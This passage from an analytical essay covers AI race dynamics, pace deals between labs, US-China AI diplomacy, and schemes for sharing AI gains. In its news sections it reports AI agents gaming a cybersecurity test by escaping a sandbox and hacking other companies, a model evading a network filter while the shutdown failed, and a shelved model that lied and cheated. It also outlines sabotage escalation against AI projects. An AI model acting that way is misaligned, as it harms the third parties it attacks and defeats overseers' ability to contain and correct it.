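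Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Some banks already work with resident government supervisors in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would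 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. The other two steps depend on people outside the company. None of the three would give one developer a share of another's profits or a say in how the other uses its models.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less supportive. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns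 and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

If leaders like pace deals and those behind do not, support should be lower the further behind a company is. The table compares companies' support with their position in the race, using the gaps estimated earlier from Epoch AI's index. The staff figures come from a count that Zvi reprints, which divides the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

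| Company | Time behind the leader, June 2026 | Staff who signed the July letter | Response to the September essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 3.3% | Agreed and promised to admit evaluators |
| Anthropic | About a week | 9.8% | Its chief executive wrote the essay |
| Google | 5 months | 1.9% | Expressed support |
| Meta | 5 months | A substantial number, share unknown | Implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary |
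| xAI | 10 months | Conspicuously absent | "Dario is right" |

The two leading companies did the most and are the only ones in the table that promised anything. Musk is an exception to this pattern because he agreed even though his company was furthest behind. But his agreement was only three words long and required him to give up nothing. He also has a stake in the leader's success, because SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

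Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, but the two companies were almost level in the race, so their positions cannot explain the difference. Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. The staff figures are also rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles, which are a poor guide to a company's headcount.

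### Fear of accidents and the wish to stay ahead

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that the industry should not police itself. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

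Some of Amodei's arguments would appeal to any leader. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he added that a company has more influence in moving its rivals towards safer practices when it is ahead, though he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei's views on timing also fit his company's interests. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI also held a long lead in 2023, and a speed limit would have kept Anthropic behind it.

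There is also good evidence that the fear is real. Axios reports that in early June Anthropic warned that AI might be close to building its own successors and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

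The employees who explained why they signed the letter mostly wrote about danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Micah Carroll feared an international race that no nation would win. Self-interest is a poor explanation for the signatures, because many people at these companies hold most of their wealth in shares that would lose value if progress slowed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for decades, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected that it opened with AI's potential to do good when experts disagree about how likely AI is to destroy civilisation.

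In November, Anthropic paused releases of new frontier models on its own, which gave OpenAI and Google a chance to catch up. A company that cared only about its lead would never do this. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead many times. He is not a neutral source, but the November pause is public, and it is difficult to explain unless Anthropic saw some danger in continuing.

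He is much less willing to take that chance with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wants limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation. A leader would need these measures to stop a rival from using the extra time to catch up. According to The Decoder, an essay he published in June also treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that close themselves off from autocracies.

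The two motives are compatible explanations. In the example above, the leader wants to slow down because it fears a disaster, and it prefers a particular form of slowdown because it wants to stay ahead.

Government pressure may also have played a part. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Companies that expect the government to hold back their models one at a time have a reason to prefer a rule that slows everyone. Fortune also suggests that these restrictions may explain the July letter's careful wording.

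Amodei's proposals for legislation, published in November, include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and general powers over the pace of development. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI again. A limit on it would bind the company that had automated most of its research, which may well be Anthropic. It could cap that company's progress rather than just slow it, while rivals with less automation kept catching up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad bargain if the safety still falls far short of what is needed.

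Politicians outside Washington have also asked for slower progress. A September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with third parties to verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with six technology executives: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia. The text, as reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, sets out four layers of control:

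- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems.
- A team inside the company checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of the company's board oversees the process and makes sure that any problems are fixed.

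The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so each can pick its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The signatories left open the option of making it law later.

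The accord is a weak pace deal. It covers how safely each company develops its own technology but does not limit how fast, and it does not mention dividing the gains. Its narrow scope probably helped it attract signatures from companies in very different positions. Zuckerberg, who two weeks earlier had seen no need for a general slowdown, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing companies and would lose money if they slowed down, but Huang could sign because the accord did not require them to. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

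A promise this easy to make is therefore poor evidence of who wants a pace deal. Anthropic and OpenAI gave better evidence when they agreed to admit evaluators, since people with an employee's access could learn a lot that a company would rather hide.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a safety channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also planned a continuing dialogue. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

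Both sides could benefit from hearing about each other's accidents, whoever is ahead. But a government that reported an accident honestly might also reveal what its most advanced systems could do, so both sides will be tempted to report as little as possible, especially about the models that matter most to the race.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first rule is broader because it covers every military decision that involves AI, not just major actions. China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to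 prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. It would be hard to monitor because satellites, which can count missile silos, cannot show whether an officer considered a strike carefully or approved whatever a computer recommended. The United States is also expanding its use of military AI. At the end of September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

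Asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win the race to develop the best AI, Bessent said that the two matters were "very different". He said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", while keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He also argued that keeping American laboratories in front was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In his account, the agreement was acceptable because it would not slow American companies or reduce the country's lead.

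Trump described the outcome as "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety rules, as long as these did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the APEC meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

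Trump refused when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, even though he says the United States is leading "by a lot" and a speed limit would keep it there. He probably refused because he fears an accident much less than Amodei does. A leader that sees little danger gains nothing from a slowdown and has to wait longer for the prize. Slowing down would also be expensive, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the value of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

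Beijing's position fits the prediction better. Xi asks for cooperation on safety, but Chinese state media attacked Amodei's plan, under which China would slow down while the chip controls stayed in place. Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and keep Washington dominant. A country that is behind has good reason to object to a slowdown on those terms.

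Trump and Xi may talk again soon. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that the United States saw the summit partly as an occasion for the two to meet.

A wider agreement on AI seems unlikely at the G20. A White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). As host, the United States also sets the agenda. It has made innovation in AI a main theme and dropped the plans for redistributing wealth that featured at the two previous summits (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). Those plans were not specifically about the gains from AI, but the G20 would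 have been a natural place to raise the subject.

### Offers to share, and with whom

For years China has talked about sharing the benefits of AI. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted, with American support, a Chinese resolution encouraging richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI and the skills to use it. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at the 2025 APEC summit and said it could help make AI a public good.

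China's proposals to share AI suit a country that is behind. If other governments come to expect that everyone will share in AI, an American winner will find it more awkward to keep everything. Offering help to poorer countries also wins China friends and customers, as its open-weight models do. So far, this help consists of training, access and advice. China has not promised anyone a fixed share of what it would own if it won, and it has not asked the United States for such a promise.

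American officials talk mostly about winning. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in a copy kept by Chiang, says "The AI race is America's to win". When Trump signed the September accord, he said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Moorhouse assumes almost the same thing, which is why insurance is so valuable in his model. But a president who believes his country is far ahead probably thinks China's chance of winning is too small to justify an even split.

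No government or company appears to have publicly proposed sharing control of advanced AI, or the gains from it, with a direct rival. They may have discussed the idea in private, but nothing in their public statements suggests that they have.

Two older documents come close to such a deal. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was an offer to a direct rival, but it was about ending the race, and OpenAI did not ask for a share of the gains in return. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay, describes a coalition of democracies that would use its lead to gain a decisive military advantage and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it.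 Its adversaries might eventually accept the same bargain and give up competing. The coalition would set the terms from a position of strength and keep control, which in Moorhouse's terms is the sort of deal a rival can expect after the winner is known.

A visible lead would explain why the United States has not offered to share advanced AI with China, but not why China has never asked, since a country that is behind should want a share most. It also does not explain why companies have not proposed sharing with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied in June, when they had the most to gain from sharing, yet they later agreed only to admit evaluators.

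Competition law, the lack of a court that could bind a government, and the fear of looking weak make deals to share advanced AI difficult even between equally matched rivals. Few American politicians would want to defend a plan that promised Beijing an equal share. When Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap between Chinese and American AI in July, the White House's AI adviser used the news to argue against regulation.

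A clear lead does not always prevent an offer, either. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The two sides disagreed mainly over who would have to trust the other first, and the talks failed. The plan concerned control of a weapon and not a division of wealth, but it would have required the leader to give up far more than anyone has proposed for AI.

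No leading developer is known to have signed the Windfall Clause, even in 2020, when no one had a clear lead and a pledge would have cost little. This is also evidence against the idea that a clear lead is the main obstacle.

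## What could make rivals uncertain, or willing, again

Companies did not sign deals to share advanced AI even when nobody had a clear lead, so renewed uncertainty may not be enough to produce a deal. But uncertainty would give a leader more reason to consider one, and so would a rival with something to offer or threaten.

### Shocks to the ranking

A new training method can narrow a lead quickly if it lets a follower do more with fewer chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with much less money and hardware than comparable American models required. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release had surprised them, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

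A shock that closed most of the gap would greatly increase the surplus from a deal. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead with a year to go, and the lead drifts at random by about six months a year, as in the earlier illustration. If a new method cut the lead to one month, the American chance of winning would fall from 88% to 57%. The surplus would rise from 67% of the prize to 98% with logarithmic utility, and from 21% to 48% with square-root utility (own arithmetic).

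After R1, Washington kept competing rather than offering to share. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July the White House declared the race America's to win. The effect of a shock can also fade before rivals can negotiate a deal. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place in about two months, while the first SALT talks on nuclear weapons took two and a half years. A surprise like R1 could probably help only a deal that negotiators had already drafted.

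A leader also has to allow for shocks that haven't happened yet. If the lead typically shifted by twelve months a year in either direction, instead of six, a seven-month lead with a year to go would give the United States a 72% chance of winning rather than 88% (own arithmetic). A government that believes breakthroughs are common should therefore be more willing to agree to a sharing deal as insurance, even when current rankings favor it.

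A rival could close the gap faster by theft than by research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A thief who copied the trained parameters of the leader's current model would have that model, but not the leader's chips or next model.

Secret theft would make a deal harder to reach. Suppose China has copied the best American model and privately puts its chances at 50%, while the United States still believes it has an 88% chance. With square-root utility, the United States wants at least 78% of the prize and China at least 26%, which adds up to more than the whole prize. If both knew about the theft and agreed that the odds were even, the surplus would be 49% (own arithmetic). China could reveal the theft, but it would then be seeking a deal with the country it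 had stolen from.

A Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking would probably have a longer effect than a good model, because it would keep adding computing power. But new factories take years to build, so the United States would have time to respond. American policy could change the balance sooner. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would provide almost a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Both sources now depend on how strictly Washington enforces its rules. Trump also lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, one of the best-known American supporters of selling advanced chips to China, and the company reinstated him on 23 November.

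A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would also upset the ranking. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. American companies would keep their existing chips but lose most of the growth they were counting on, while China could keep making its own weaker chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race makes a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. The two countries' odds might become more even, but their governments would be at war or close to it, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's promise to share.

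### When the leader has to stop

A leader can also lose ground by pausing training. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported that one kind of training was paused for two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

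OpenAI paused training again in September. On the 20th, an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access, because its own tests had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected them to the outside world.

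In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). But on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

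These interruptions were too short to change the odds much. Suppose two companies are level with a year to go, and the gap between them typically shifts by six months a year in either company's favor. An 11-day stop would cut one company's chance of finishing ahead from 50% to about 48%, and a two-month stop would cut it to 37% (own arithmetic). The effect is smaller if rivals stop too, as Anthropic did when it paused releases at the end of November. A fault in one company's models may well exist in another's, so a pause is also a warning to competitors. It therefore strengthens the case for slowing down together more than the case for sharing.

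A longer stop is possible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and Exame reports that OpenAI admits future models may find other gaps. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead with a year to go, but has a one-in-five chance of a stop long enough for China to win. The American chance of winning falls from 88% to 70%, and with square-root utility the surplus from a deal roughly doubles, from 21% to 41%. The United States would then barely be willing to accept an even split (own arithmetic). But it would have to believe that China would not run into the same danger.

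### What a clear national lead leaves open

Even if everyone knew the United States would build the most advanced AI first, they could still be uncertain about what would happen next. The table lists several kinds of uncertainty and the deals each could support.

| Still uncertain | Who could make a deal | What they could agree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the leader can control its AI | The United States and China, or rival companies | To slow down and share safety methods |
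| Whether companies or the government will hold power | The American government and AI companies | To exchange part of the profits for protection against seizure |
| Which party or faction will govern | Political parties within one country | To limit what any government may do with AI |
| How much there will be to own | Anyone who expects to keep something | To insure the more cautious party against a small total |

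Uncertainty about keeping control of AI is the most frightening of these, but it gives rivals no extra reason to insure each other. If American AI escaped control and ruined both countries, the United States would have nothing left to share. As in the earlier disaster example, the danger gives rivals a reason to make a sharing deal only if the deal also makes a disaster less likely.

The government of the leading country may not be the winner. AI companies own the models, but the government has already delayed some of their releases, and it might seize a company that approached a decisive strategic advantage. If a company and its government each had an even chance of ending up in control, they would have as much to gain from a deal as two evenly matched countries. The government could promise not to nationalise the company, and the company could promise the public a share of its profits.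 Courts could enforce these promises at first, though a legislature might later change the law. China would want promises from both the company and the government, because a treaty with Washington would be worth little if the company held the power.

Nobody knows who will run either government when the most advanced AI arrives, and a deal between Trump and Xi might end when either leaves office. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026. The new Congress takes office in January, and Democrats are signalling that they will push for stricter chip controls. Trump has two years left in office. He told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials, though most observers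 expect him to win a fourth term.

Uncertainty about who will hold power could also encourage a deal within a country. Even if the United States were certain to win, Democrats and Republicans could each have about an even chance of holding the presidency at the time. Both would have reason to prevent the winner of a single election from using AI to stay in power, perhaps by requiring consent from Congress and the courts for certain uses. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has similarly explained the spread of strong constitutional courts as insurance for parties that expect to lose elections one day. A deal between the parties looks like the most workable one still possible when one country has a clear lead, since they already share courts and a constitution. But it would do little for people outside the United States.

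Uncertainty about total resources can support a deal too. In an example from Moorhouse's appendix, Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, with equal odds. Annie cares only about her average, and Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the good case and she gives him 8 in the bad case, her average rises from 55 units to 66 and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. This kind of deal can work even if both know who is ahead. But Bob must own something in the good case to give Annie, and the loser of a race for everything would own nothing.

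### What China's minerals can buy

A follower that cannot make the leader doubt that it will win may still make winning harder. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Semiconductors, satellites and weapons depend on such materials.

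Beijing has used this leverage against chip controls before. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after Biden widened the controls. It restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and extended the restrictions in October. Bloomberg's reporters say this pressure helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of October, and China suspended the measures for a year.

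The truce has held, but shakily. In June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export-control list and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). In November the United States issued its rule on foreign data centres, and China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings. China threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of its minerals ban, this time for only two months, to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that China has kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

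So far China has used its minerals to win delays and concessions on trade. In principle, it could also use them to negotiate for a share of advanced AI. Suppose an embargo would slow American chipmaking enough to cut the United States' chance of winning from 88% to 80%. With square-root utility, the smallest share of the prize the United States would accept in a deal would fall from 78% to 64% (own arithmetic). But an embargo would also hurt Chinese exporters, and each threat gives the United States another reason to find other suppliers. China's leverage will also weaken if advanced AI leads to substitutes for the minerals or better ways to extract them. If China wants to trade that leverage for a share of advanced AI, it should do so early.

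### Threats to disable a rival's project

A threat to stop the leader from winning at all would give the follower much more leverage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers can already make this threat, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival close to dominance expects either to be at the rival's mercy or to suffer when the rival loses control of its AI. Either outcome gives the state a reason to disable the rival's project, and a rival that expects this has less reason to pursue dominance.

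Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. Spies first learn what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers then secretly damage its training data or chips so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks or threats against other targets. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles but could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the work before it was finished.

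A believable threat of this kind would greatly change the bargaining. In Moorhouse's example, each power controls 10 units today. Suppose the United States has a 99% chance of winning if China leaves its project alone, but China has a 50% chance of disabling it, which would leave both at 10 units. With square-root utility, the least the United States would accept falls from 98% of the prize to 26%, and the surplus rises from 2% to 74%. A 30% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to make it accept an even split, or 9% with logarithmic utility (own arithmetic). Most of the added surplus comes from saving a prize that sabotage would otherwise destroy, so a follower could get good terms even when nobody doubted who was ahead.

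Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose such a split. They want the standoff to buy time and suggest that states use it to demand inspections and perhaps joint off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and describe deterrence as a natural route to enforceable agreements, because wary rivals won't accept a halt that nobody can verify or enforce.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended. Arnold argues that each side would have to watch the other's progress much more closely than it can. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much, as R1 showed. China might provoke a mistaken American attack by buying chips for a national cloud service, or make a breakthrough that Washington missed. A state that expected sabotage would also have a reason to publish false evidence that it was behind. The forum post *the jackpot jinx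 or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues more broadly that MAIM never reaches a stable equilibrium and encourages miscalculation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. That is a fair defence of MAIM as policy, but it does not help a government judge whether the other side is a month or a year from winning.

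Tan compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike costs I and destroys the enemy's weapons with probability π, but otherwise brings retaliation that does damage D. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With a cost of 10 and damage of 500, that threshold is 137.5 for a strike with an 80% chance of success and 4,600 for one with a 10% chance (own arithmetic). Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore help keep the peace. Tan argues that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on attacks before anyone wins, not on retaliation afterwards. Rivals would therefore need enough time to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI that improves itself would take months or years to reach superintelligence, while another critic, David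 Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening to destroy a state's AI project gives the state no reason to stop, because it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still slow the project and steer it away from the riskiest methods. The objection would also be weaker if the threat came with an offer to share, because a leader that stopped would then receive some of the benefits instead of nothing.

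The threat of sabotage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. OpenAI has just cut its training systems off from the internet to stop its models from getting out, and similar barriers could also help block intruders. Neither government appears to have publicly announced a policy of sabotaging the other's AI projects. For now, MAIM mainly gives the leader a reason to worry, and an angry or frightened government could respond by attacking first.

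### Terms for a favourite

Any deal with a clear favourite will have to be unequal. If the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, it gains from any guaranteed share above about 40% with logarithmic utility, or above about 81% with square-root utility. Its rival will accept almost any share, since its minimum is only about 1.2% even with square-root utility. A split of 85 to 15 would therefore benefit both. With square-root utility, the favourite would get 8,500 of 10,000 units instead of a gamble it values at about 8,120, and the rival would get 1,500 instead of a gamble it values at 119 (own arithmetic). A 15% share could still support a rich and independent country.

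The parties could instead guarantee the loser a small minimum share of the prize and leave the race otherwise unchanged. With square-root utility, a party with a 90% chance of winning would agree to a minimum of up to about 4.4%. A 4% minimum would raise the value of the rival's position from 119 units to about 770 (own arithmetic). Negotiators might also share only one kind of resource, as Forethought suggests. Rights to space resources that no one can use yet, for example, might be easier to give away than factories or weapons.

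The two governments' trade truce, whose main parts expire on 10 January 2027, suggests that time limits suit them. They can renew such a deal even when they distrust each other, because neither has to promise much. AI-sharing deals this short would offer the loser very little insurance, but they could help build confidence or keep supplies moving while negotiators worked on a longer one.

Side payments could go in both directions. A follower might offer the leader secure supplies of minerals, access to its market or the use of its factories. A leader might offer money, protection or access to AI in return for a promise to stop dangerous research. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power about the same, from power-sharing, which changes it. The United States could offer access to models one to three generations behind its best, and could monitor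 their use, slow them down or cut off access later. These restrictions make the offer safer for the United States but less valuable to China, because the United States could end access at will.

The essay argues that Washington might have to share power as well as benefits if it wanted Beijing to give up its own advanced AI programme. It suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But the essay leaves open how to bind a leader that is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

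### Shares in place of treaties

Rivals could also get part of the gains by owning shares in one another's companies. Under Nick Bostrom's proposal for open global investment, companies would develop AGI and sell shares widely abroad, including to rival governments, while the host government promised not to seize them. In one version, a single country could own up to perhaps 20% of the leading company. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, so a foreign investor might receive profits without much control. The company could also place data centres in several countries, making it harder for its host government to seize everything.

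When the leader is visible, buying a stake in it has a practical advantage over a treaty, because the buyer pays in advance. A fifth of Anthropic, for example, would cost $300 billion to $400 billion at the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion expected in October (own arithmetic). China could afford such a stake, since it has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves.

The shares would still pay out only while the winner respected property rights, and Bostrom acknowledges that a rival government might buy them and keep racing. Wide ownership would give powerful people in the winner's country a personal reason to defend those rights, which offers some protection but isn't the same as an enforceable treaty. The more immediate obstacle is political. American presidents can block foreign purchases on security grounds, and a government that won't rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese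 companies is unlikely to let Beijing buy a fifth of a leading developer. Small holdings by private investors and friendly governments look much more likely.

A swap could give the favourite something in return. Suppose the odds favour the United States nine to one, and it gives China a claim to 5% of what it would win in exchange for a claim to 30% of what China would win. With square-root utility, the value of the American position would rise from about 8,120 units to 8,690, and the value of the Chinese position from 119 to about 810 (own arithmetic). The United States would accept because it gives up only a small share of its own winnings to protect itself against a loss it considers unlikely. But the terms would look very unfair to the Chinese public, and China's government might refuse them for that reason alone.

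### Whether hiding the lead would help

Even if knowledge of the lead prevents deals, companies and governments may not make them possible again by keeping their capabilities secret. In Hirshleifer's argument, people can insure each other only while neither side knows who will lose, and a developer that hides its best model still knows what it can do. A rival that thinks it is level may then reject terms that reflect the leader's true strength, as in the earlier example of a privately tested training method.

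The two sides could try to avoid finding out who is ahead until they have signed, but companies constantly test their models to sell them and to check that they are safe. Neither government could trust the other not to look. Secrecy would also make the threat of sabotage more dangerous, because outsiders could not tell whether a hidden project was about to win. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque race behind strong defences would invite panic.

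The harm that secrecy would do to safety is easier to see. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that hid its capabilities from everyone would lose this kind of help, and any organisations its agents attacked might never learn who was responsible.

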